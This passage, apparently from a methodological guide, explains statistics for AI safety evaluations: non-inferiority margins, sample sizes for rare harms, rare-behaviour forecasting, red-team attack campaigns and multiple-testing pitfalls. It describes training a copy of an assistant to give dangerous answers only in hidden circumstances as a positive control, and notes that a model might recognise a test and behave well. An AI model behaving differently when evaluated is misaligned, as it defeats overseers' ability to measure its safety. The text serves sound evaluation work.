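With b = 12, c = 8 and n = 4,000, this is about 0.11 points. The one-sided 95% limits on the difference are about −0.08 and 0.28 points. If the company's plan allows a margin of 0.3 points, the same data support some claims and not others:

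| Claim about the new version | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bound: its harm rate is below 1% | Upper limit on its own rate below 1% | Shown (0.84%) |
| Superiority: it is safer than the old one | Upper limit on the difference below 0 | Not shown |
| Non-inferiority: it is worse by less than 0.3 points | Upper limit on the difference below 0.3 | Shown |
| Equivalence: it differs by less than 0.3 points either way | Both limits between −0.3 and 0.3 | Shown |

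In a non-inferiority test, the new version is presumed worse by at least the margin until the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends such tests when a new model has advantages that its score does not reflect, such as lower cost or a simpler design.

Showing equivalence takes two one-sided tests at 5% each. One must rule out that the new version is worse by 0.3 points or more, and the other that it is better by 0.3 points or more. The company rarely needs the second test for a product, since a safer assistant is not a problem. It does need the second test when it replaces part of the evaluation, for example with a cheaper judge, because a judge that reports less harm could be missing it. Gringras used an equivalence margin in the scaffold study for a similar reason.

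Without pairing, the new version would not have shown non-inferiority. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 4,000 prompts with the same counts, the upper limit would have been 0.37 points. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models, so pairing will often narrow the interval. The formula is a normal approximation, and evaluators should use an exact method when there are far fewer disagreements than the 20 in this example.

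According to E9, flaws in a comparison like this tend to favour the new version. *Through the looking glass*, a review of non-inferiority trials, reports that European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. AI evaluators have no ethical obstacle to a similar check. They can run a version without safeguards on the same prompts and require the test to show that this version is worse.

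Mixing up the groups also makes non-inferiority easier to show. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of falsely claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A company could make the same false claim about a new model if its software silently sent some of the new version's prompts to the old one.

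### Reversing the burden of proof

A smaller test shows how much the presumption matters. With 1,000 prompts, the old version gives 4 harmful responses and the new one gives 8, with both versions failing on 2 of the same prompts. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with confidence limits of −0.06 and 0.86.

The harm rate has doubled in the sample, but whether the company acts on that depends on what it presumes. If it presumes that the new version is no worse, it looks for significant evidence to the contrary. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.14, so the company finds none and releases the update. If it presumes that the new version is worse by at least 0.3 points, it has to rule that out before releasing the update. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.86 points, so the company can't rule it out and keeps the old version.

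Zhang and colleagues simulated these rules for updates that must not decline too far on any slice of the test, such as a language or topic. One of 32 slices had declined slightly further than the plan allowed. A rule that releases an update unless it detects harm released this one in 99.7% of trials, partly because correcting for 32 comparisons made harm harder to detect. A rule based on the observed decline released it in 41% of trials, and a non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%.

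That update was barely unacceptable, so the simulation exaggerates the practical damage. But Zhang and colleagues also calculate a case where the true decline is four times the permitted amount. With a small test, the update would still be released 56% of the time under the rule that blocks updates only when harm is detected, and less than 0.1% of the time under the non-inferiority rule.

The stricter presumption can block real improvements. When Zhang and colleagues applied their procedure to small models that read handwritten digits, it rejected every update. In one set of runs, the proposed models averaged 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the old ones, but 35 to 37 test images for each digit were too few for the improvement to pass.

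Bhardwaj proposes a compromise for comparing two versions of an agent. The new version passes if the test finds no significant decline and had enough power to detect a decline of a stated size. With 90% power, this is in effect a non-inferiority test that passes an agent that has declined by that amount at most 10% of the time, as long as the power calculation used realistic rates. Without the power requirement, an agent that has declined would again be more likely to pass a smaller test.

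When a study finds no significant effect, its authors should say how large an effect they could have missed. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden actions had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them. They add that their test could not reliably detect differences smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points, so a smaller effect remains possible.

### How margins creep

A company that compares each version only with the last can pass a series of updates that together make the product much worse. In this example, each version is 0.2 points worse than the one before, within the margin of 0.3:

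| Version | True harm rate | Change from the previous version | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | | |
| 2 | 0.7% | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9% | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 1.3% | +0.2 | +0.8 |

With a large enough sample, every update would pass a non-inferiority test against the version before it, but version 4 would exceed the 1% boundary and version 5 would be more than twice as harmful as version 1.

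Medical researchers call this bio-creep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time. A new version can also be safer, so creep is not inevitable. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, though several changes were small enough to be noise. Such changes may cancel out over many updates, but not if the developer keeps using up the margin, for instance by loosening the safeguards a little each time to reduce needless refusals.

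One remedy is to compare every version with a fixed reference, such as version 1. A company may no longer be able to run version 1 later, so it should keep the prompts and responses. Another remedy, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is to limit the total decline across all updates. In medicine, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends tying margins partly to the original placebo trials of the reference drug. The simplest protection is to require an absolute bound as well as non-inferiority. An absolute bound would almost certainly stop version 4 in the table, however it compared with version 3.

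### Where the boundary comes from

Statistical methods can't determine whether 1% is the right boundary. The most direct way to choose a boundary is to start from how much harm the company, its users or a regulator would tolerate. If an assistant receives two million requests of the tested kind each year, a rate of 1% means 20,000 harmful responses. If at most 2,000 are acceptable, the boundary has to be 0.1%, and passing then requires at least 2,995 prompts, even if none of them produces a harmful response.

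Evaluators can also base the boundary on how often people who do the same work give harmful answers. Trained staff could answer the test prompts, and reviewers could score the staff's and the assistant's answers by the same rule without knowing who wrote them. If the staff gave 12 harmful answers in 1,000, the one-sided confidence limits around their 1.2% rate would be 0.7% and 1.9%. Evaluators should therefore test the difference between the assistant and the staff instead of treating 1.2% as exact. A human baseline may still be too lenient, since an assistant can repeat the same mistake to far more people than any employee could.

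Using an earlier model as the baseline takes fewer resources, but it is useful only if there is good evidence that the model was safe. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* warns that comparing two treatments that both lack such evidence would typically add little knowledge. Similarly, we would typically learn little from finding that an update is no worse than a model that was not properly tested.

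Drug regulators have a more developed method for setting margins, described for the United States in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that investigators consider two margins and should use the narrower one. One preserves part of the older drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other reflects the smallest difference that matters clinically. If an assistant's safeguards reduce harmful responses from 2% to 0.5%, preserving half of that effect would allow an increase of 0.75 percentage points. But if an increase of 0.3 points already matters to users, the margin should be 0.3 points. The same article notes that investigators may choose wide margins to avoid the cost of a huge trial. AI evaluators would be making the same choice if they set the boundary by the number of prompts they can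 afford to run.

A company can also consider how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. If a false pass is R times as bad, the company should release the assistant only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + R). A 5% threshold corresponds to R = 19. This calculation needs a Bayesian probability, because a confidence level is not the probability that a particular assistant is safe. With a uniform prior and 1,000 prompts, the rule allows up to 5 harmful responses when R is 10, 4 when R is 19 and 3 when R is 50.

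The ratio determines how sure the company must be that the harm rate is below 1%, but the company still has to choose that 1% boundary. The ratio is also crude, because it treats every false pass as equally bad, whether the true rate is 1.1% or 10%. A company that can estimate damage and benefit more closely could instead look for the break-even rate, where the damage from harmful responses equals the benefit from harmless ones. If one harmful response does 100 times as much damage as one harmless response does good, that rate is about 1%.

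## Choosing the sample size, and what to do when harm is rare

The smallest test that can pass the assistant, with 299 prompts, allows no harmful responses, but a larger one can allow a few. Each row below gives the fewest prompts that keep the exact upper limit under 1% with that many harmful responses, and then the chance of a pass for assistants with different true rates:

| Prompts | Harmful responses allowed | True rate 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1% |
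|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 55% | 41% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 59% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 87% | 71% | 39% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 93% | 80% | 46% | 5% |
| 913 | 4 | over 99% | 96% | 86% | 52% | 5% |

Plotting the pass rates in one row against the true rate gives that test's operating characteristic curve. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the boundary and then drop straight to zero. Real curves fall more gradually, but they get steeper as the sample size increases.

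An assistant exactly at the boundary passes each of the five tests just under 5% of the time. The tests differ in how often a good assistant passes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% gives 0.6 harmful responses on average in 299 prompts, and even one prevents it from passing, which happens 45% of the time. In 628 prompts it gives about 1.3 on average, but the test allows two. A company that wants at least 80% power at a planning rate of 0.2% needs 628 prompts, and one that wants 90% needs 773.

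Adding prompts can lower a test's power. The 1,000-prompt test in the running example allows 4 harmful responses, the same as a 913-prompt test, so the extra 87 prompts give the assistant more chances to fail. At a true rate of 0.3%, power is 82% with 1,000 prompts and 86% with 913. The larger test has a lower false-pass rate, 2.9% instead of almost 5%, but evaluators who only need to keep that rate under 5% should pick a size from the table.

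The required sample size rises steeply as the planning rate approaches the boundary. To have at least 80% power, the evaluators need about 1,900 prompts at a planning rate of 0.5%, about 6,000 at 0.7%, and about 60,000 at 0.9%. A company whose assistant is only slightly better than the boundary may find it cheaper to improve the assistant than to show that it passes.

### What a pilot can and cannot settle

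A pilot is a poor source for the planning rate when harm is rare. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2% gives no harmful responses to 200 pilot prompts 67% of the time, and exactly one 27% of the time, so the estimated rate will usually be 0% or 0.5%. Evaluators who relied on the 0% estimate would choose the 299-prompt test, which this assistant passes only about half the time, while those who relied on the 0.5% estimate would run three times as many prompts as they needed.

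The number of harmful responses in an earlier version's full test is usually a better guide to the harm rate than a pilot. Without that count, evaluators can calculate the power at several plausible rates and choose a sample size that gives acceptable power even at the worst of them. The pilot is still useful for estimating how often the judge makes mistakes and how similar the responses to related prompts are. If those responses are similar, evaluators multiply the number of prompts by the design effect.

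Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used a pilot in this way. They tested AI agents on simulated hacking tasks, including one where the agent had to find a piece of information and use it later. They suspected that agents got stuck because they confused two kinds of network service, so they wrote a hint explaining the difference. In the pilot, they ran five versions of the task three times each: with the hint, with an irrelevant message of the same length, and with no message. They used the results to settle the hint's wording and calculate that the main study needed 92 new versions.

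They kept the pilot results out of the main analysis. In the pilot, the agent found the information in four of five runs with the irrelevant message and two of five with no message, which suggested that any interruption helped. In the main study the order reversed, with 64.7% for the irrelevant message and 72.9% for no message. The hint did help, since among the complete pairs the agent found the information in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the irrelevant message.

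Pooling five runs with more than 80 would hardly have changed those percentages. Pooling is riskier in a pass-fail test, because a company may go ahead only after a pilot that looks good. An assistant with a true harm rate of 1% has about a 13% chance of giving no harmful responses in a 200-prompt pilot. Suppose the company repeats the pilot until that happens, then adds 99 new prompts and reports all 299. The assistant only has to get through the 99 new prompts without a harmful response, so its chance of passing is 37%, compared with 5% if all 299 were new.

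### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Showing that a new version is safer than the old one can take many more prompts than showing that its harm rate is below 1%. In a comparison, power is the probability of detecting a stated difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each version. The figure matches the usual formula for comparing two independent proportions, p₁ and p₂:

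prompts per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 is the same as before, and the 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.005, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 3,679. A two-sided test needs about 4,670.

The comparison takes 7,358 responses in all. If the evaluators only wanted to show that the new version's rate is below 1%, about 1,900 would give the same power at a true rate of 0.5%. The comparison needs more because the old version's rate is also uncertain. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 1,950 prompts would be enough, although each version would have to answer all of them. Rare failures may not overlap enough to produce a correlation that high.

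Kaur applies the calculation to eight published test suites, assuming that each version answers every prompt once. The power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for a SafetyBench subset of 2,100. For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, the power is 22.6%, so a developer who achieved that reduction would fail to show it more than three times out of four.

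AdvBench works better for bounding a rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts, the upper limit on its harmful-response rate is 0.57%, below the 1% boundary. The limit stays below 1% even with one harmful response, so an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% would pass about 72% of the time. Kaur argues that critics who report only the power of comparisons understate what a clean result can establish.

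A clean result says much less about rarer harm. Kaur calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would show no harm at all:

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

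Kaur calls these probabilities "false certification", but a clean result is a false pass only if the model's rate is at or above the boundary. A model with a rate of 0.1% should pass when the boundary is 1%. If the boundary is 0.1%, it is unsafe, and a rule that passed every clean result on AdvBench would pass it 59% of the time.

These numbers reflect sample size and are a poor measure of the suites' quality. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite, assumed the same harm rates for all, and treated the prompts as independent. Related prompts would make a clean result from an unsafe model more likely. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test for over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur considers the exact percentages less reliable than the broad conclusion that these suites can detect a harm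 rate of 1% but not one of 0.01%.

### A biology trial with nine successes

Experiments with people can also have too few events. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would help people with little laboratory experience carry out steps used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of its 153 participants to use the internet without language models, and the other 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless versions of the tasks. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

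Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had expected 40.4% and 18.8% based on pilot simulations, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey expected 27% and 12%, which was also far too high. The team had registered a test based on the normal approximation, but it didn't work with so few successes, so they replaced it with an exact test before they learned who was in which group.

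The difference in success rates between novices with and without language models was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). This doesn't show that the models give no help, because the test assumed that from the start. The confidence interval is more informative. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without them was 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%. The data are compatible with models that badly hinder novices, make no difference, or more than double their chance of success.

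The team had planned to detect an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%. That is a factor of 2.15, which lies inside the interval for the ratio. It is also an increase of 21.6 percentage points, which the data rule out, since an interval for the difference, built from Wilson limits, runs from about −10 to +7 points. A plan for such a trial should therefore say whether the effect that matters is a ratio, which suits the question of how much the models add to a novice's ability, or a difference, which measures how many more people would succeed.

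Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 90% power would take about 350 people per group.

Hong and colleagues also found more information in steps that more people completed. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, but with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is exploratory. If a future team expects few people to finish, it could make progress through the steps its primary endpoint, provided it can show that progress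 predicts success.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose at least 95% power for studies of harmful uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from a model. They set the target this high because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. Researchers would calculate the sample size from the smallest effect that raises a safety concern, and would need an equivalence test to claim that a model's uplift is too small to matter.

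The choice of that smallest effect can change the required sample size far more than raising power from 90% to 95%. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example. If the starting success rate is 6.6%, a trial needs roughly 50 people per group to detect that increase with 95% power. The biology trial was large enough by that standard, and its upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold increase. To detect a doubling with 95% power, it would have needed about 440 people per group.

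### Three million clean responses

Some harms would be unacceptable even once in a million responses. At that rate, an assistant that gave a billion responses a year would cause 1,000 incidents. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million responses with no harmful ones. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2 per million would pass that test only 55% of the time, as in the 299-prompt test. Raising that to 87% would take nearly 6.3 million responses, with two harmful ones allowed.

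Computers can generate three million responses, but checking them by hand at one minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An automated judge with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 300, which people could review in a day or so. If the judge also missed a fifth of the harmful responses, the evaluators would need 3.75 million responses to compensate. They would also need millions of prompts that resemble real requests and are not just variations on a few thousand templates.

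Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most a test could feasibly use. When a test of that size compares a given harm rate with half that rate, finding no harm less than doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and an automated test could exceed it. But the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so using ten times as many prompts only extends the test to harms that are ten times as rare.

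Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

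Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder than showing that it matches them. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. At that distance, the expected upper confidence limit on the fleet's rate roughly equals the human rate, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would have only about an even chance of showing it. The normal approximation used for that estimate gives about 11 billion miles for 80% power. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes estimates of this kind for relying on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, for which Kalra and Paddock used the binomial distribution.

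Unlike car makers, evaluators of a chat assistant can run thousands of test conversations at once without endangering anyone on the road. But both groups can run out of time before a rare failure appears. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and that developers need other methods.

### Attacks checked on a model that fails

Evaluators can try to provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it. The strength of the evidence from an attack that finds nothing depends on how often the same attack succeeds against unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which an attack campaign works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the campaign fails on 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable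 ones. To shift the odds as much with a fixed set of prompts that separates harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, evaluators would need about 4,400 responses, none of them harmful.

A high success rate on unsafe models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the campaign worked on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure would raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages, so a second trial means starting again with another tester or random seed.

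To measure how well an attack works on unsafe models, evaluators need a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability or flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Evaluators also need enough control runs. If 9 of 10 campaigns succeed, the one-sided lower limit on the success rate is only about 61%. At that rate, a failed campaign against the assistant shifts the odds by a factor of 2.3, compared with 9 at the observed rate of 90%.

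A poorly chosen control can make the attack look more effective than it is. An assistant without any safeguards may give in to every campaign, including clumsy ones, so testing against it gives little evidence of whether the attack would find a well-hidden flaw. A better control fails about as rarely as the assistant being tested might. Developers could build one by training a copy of that assistant to give dangerous answers only in unusual circumstances, which they keep from the testers. Even so, Kaur warns that the control's success rate would be misleading if a model recognised the test and behaved well.

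Evaluators also need to know whether an agent reached the step that tests the capability. Shao and colleagues worked out a valid solution to every task in advance, so an agent could not fail because the task was impossible. But in their first runs of the task that required agents to reuse information, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of 15 times, and in nine of those failures it never found the information it was supposed to reuse. It would have been wrong to read the failures as an inability to reuse information, and in a test for dangerous capabilities that mistake would have given evaluators false reassurance.

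The hint removed much of that obstacle for Gemini 2.5 Flash but had the opposite effect for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. Evaluators should therefore repeat their control runs when they move to a new model, ideally with a control built from that model.

A series of failed attack campaigns suggests that skilled attackers would struggle to get a harmful response, which may be what matters for bomb-making instructions. It doesn't measure the harm rate for ordinary users, so it cannot show that the rate is below one in a million.

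### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that finds no harmful responses doesn't show how likely each prompt is to produce one. Of two prompts that the model refuses in the test, one might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability and uses it to forecast harms that a small test would miss.

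Evaluators who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word can calculate how likely a prompt is to produce a particular dangerous answer, even if the model never writes it. Those who can't see them have to estimate this elicitation probability by collecting many responses to each prompt. In either case, they then take the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and transform each probability p to −log(−log p). In the tail of many distributions, the transformed values fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The evaluators fit that line and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

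Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the 10 most likely to draw a dangerous answer each do so with a probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the single most likely does so with a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further tenfold narrowing also reduces it by a third, it falls to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then draw the dangerous answer about 1.7% of the time, even though the test might not have produced it once.

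Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that another model wrote to obtain instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes in that experiment. The method also did better than a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst.

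The forecasting method is less accurate when it predicts something closer to the harm rate, the probability that at least one response in a whole deployment contains a specific dangerous answer. With 1,000 test prompts, those forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a telltale keyword, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

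A company could not yet use these forecasts to pass an assistant under the running example's rule. They have no confidence limits, and Jones and colleagues found that 34% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were too low. A company that treated a forecast as an upper limit would therefore be wrong far more often than the 5% cap on false passes allows. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they had started with, always from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when an attempt fails.

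A forecast can still be a good reason to hold back a release. If it predicts that a prompt will soon get through, developers can look at the worst prompts in the test and fix what they have in common.

### Confidence from outside the test

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven without accidents. The researcher argues that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. AI developers can make a similar case, for example if they removed dangerous biology from the training data or if a separate filter checks every response.

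Earlier evidence can reduce the sample size a company needs, as a simple Bayesian calculation shows. Suppose the rate of catastrophic responses is either practically zero or two in a million, and the company wants to be 95% sure that it is practically zero. If earlier evidence already makes the company 90% sure, it needs about 370,000 test responses, none of them catastrophic. If it starts out only 50% sure, it needs about 1.5 million.

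The weakness is that most of the final confidence comes from how sure someone was before testing. After 100,000 clean responses, a company that began 90% sure would be 92% sure, while an outsider who began at 50% would reach only 55%. The researcher on the mailing list acknowledges this and notes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

If the company wants to count prior evidence towards the verdict, the plan should state the starting probability, the evidence for it and who assessed that evidence. The team should settle all of this before the test and also report the result for a more sceptical starting point. It should avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the company's confidence comes from the filter and the test ran with the filter on, the clean responses partly confirm what the company already assumed.

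### Declaring that the test cannot certify the harm

If none of this provides enough evidence, the plan should say in advance that the test cannot show the harm is rare enough to pass. Kaur proposes stating this for any harm that is probably too rare for a feasible test, and listing the other evidence the company relies on. After 520 clean responses, the report would give an upper limit of one in 174 on the rate of harmful responses, instead of saying only that the evaluators saw none.

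With a boundary of one in a million, a test of 10,000 prompts is too small for the assistant to pass. The test is still worth running because one harmful response would be enough to fail the assistant. A single harmful response in as many as 51,000 prompts puts the lower limit above the boundary.

The most likely result, though, is that the test finds no harm and is inconclusive. A company that never released after an inconclusive result might never release anything, so it will be tempted to treat that result as a pass. It would do better to specify in the plan the restrictions under which it can release anyway. For example, it could release the assistant without the feature most likely to cause the harm, or only to a small group of users whose conversations it can monitor. Whoever approves the release would then know they are accepting a risk that the test could not measure.

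## Several endpoints, early looks and repeated attempts

So far the evaluators have measured one endpoint in one test and looked at the result once. Real plans usually cover several kinds of harm, evaluators can look at results as they come in, and a company whose assistant fails will want to try again. All of these can give an unsafe assistant extra chances to pass.

### When every endpoint has to pass

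Suppose the assistant has to pass on all ten endpoints, one for each kind of harm, and the evaluators test each at the 5% level. If the assistant is unsafe, its true rate is at or above the boundary on at least one endpoint. A false pass requires it to pass on that endpoint, which happens at most 5% of the time, and on the other nine too. The false-pass rate for the whole test is therefore at most 5% without any correction. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) calls this the intersection-union principle and credits it to a 1982 paper by Berger.

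Requiring a pass on all ten endpoints makes acceptable assistants more likely to fail. If the endpoints are independent and each has 90% power, an acceptable assistant passes all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 773 prompts per endpoint, an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% on every endpoint would pass about 48% of the time. Raising that pass rate to about 90% takes 1,182 prompts per endpoint.

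Hait applies the same principle to uncertainty about who will use a system. Evaluators who don't know whether role-play will make up 5% or 25% of requests can require the assistant to pass under both mixes, testing each at the full 5% significance level. Computing a separate interval for each type of request takes many more observations. In a simplified comparison of two systems with ten equally common types of request, Hait finds that building the overall result from ten separate intervals takes at least about ten times as many observations as pooling the data.

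### When one pass is enough

The chance of a false pass grows with the number of tests when the company benefits from any single pass. Suppose it will release the assistant in each language in which it passes. If the true rate is exactly 1% in three languages, and the assistant has a 5% chance of passing in each, the chance of at least one false pass is 14%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and stops at the first one that is too large. (The p-value here is the probability of so low a count if the true rate were 1%.) Evaluators can also fix the order of the languages in advance, test each at the full 5% and stop at the first that does not pass. Here are results for 1,000 prompts in each language:

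| Language, in the fixed order | Harmful responses | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 0.3% | pass | pass | pass |
| Spanish | 3 | 1.0% | pass | pass | pass |
| Hindi | 4 | 2.9% | no pass | pass | pass |

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, just as Bonferroni does, and never passes fewer endpoints, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni here. Testing in a fixed order works well when one language matters most or is most likely to pass. But if Hindi had come first and given 5 harmful responses, the assistant could not have passed in any language.

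### Corrections that hide hazards

When evaluators presume the assistant is safe and look for evidence of harm, a strict correction for multiple tests can make them miss a real hazard. Suppose they test 20 topics with 500 prompts each, and the true rate of harmful responses is 2.5% in one topic. Testing each topic at the 5% level, they would flag any topic with at least 10 harmful responses, and would catch the hazardous one about 80% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would rise to 13, and they would catch it only 48% of the time.

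Without the correction, the evaluators would flag at least one topic about 47% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1% in all 20 topics. That is reasonable if a flag only leads to a retest with fresh prompts, but such a flag would be a poor basis for publicly declaring the assistant dangerous.

If the evaluators presume the assistant unsafe in every topic, most of the conflict goes away, because a dangerous topic then passes at most 5% of the time, even without a correction. This approach requires a larger sample.

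Kaur bases the sample size on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. A regulator who considers a false pass a hundred times as bad, and who thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely before the test, should want at least 915 clean responses before accepting the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the number rises to 9,204. By this reasoning, a clean result should require more evidence when missing a hazard would be worse, whereas a correction applied to a search for harm makes it easier to get.

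### Ten candidates and one winner

Suppose a company tests ten candidate versions of the assistant on independent sets of prompts, and each version is exactly at the boundary. If each has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With the 1,000-prompt test, where each version has a 2.9% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is still 25%. The company would release the version that passed, and there would be no sign of a problem in a report on that test alone.

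The best candidate also tends to look better than it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If all ten have a true rate of 1%, the lowest count in 1,000 prompts each will be 5 or less about half the time. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the winner's curse affects even a researcher who compares several prompts on one set of labelled data and reports the best score.

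Choosing the best of several candidates on a small test can produce a large apparent gain by luck alone. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimated how large this gain would be if no candidate were really better. The median was 2.6 percentage points with 9 candidates and 100 questions, and 6.2 points with 20 candidates and 50 questions. In one run, the only change the optimiser accepted raised the score on the selection data by 0.8 points but lowered it on the test data by 6.2.

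Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the problem on eleven open models. They used two automatic methods to search for good prompts for mathematics and law questions, then scored the candidates on a separate set of questions. When they used that same set both to choose the best candidate and to report its score, the average score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Their method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the set in half, using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It came within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

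The gap also affected decisions. With random search on mathematics, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for SIREN.

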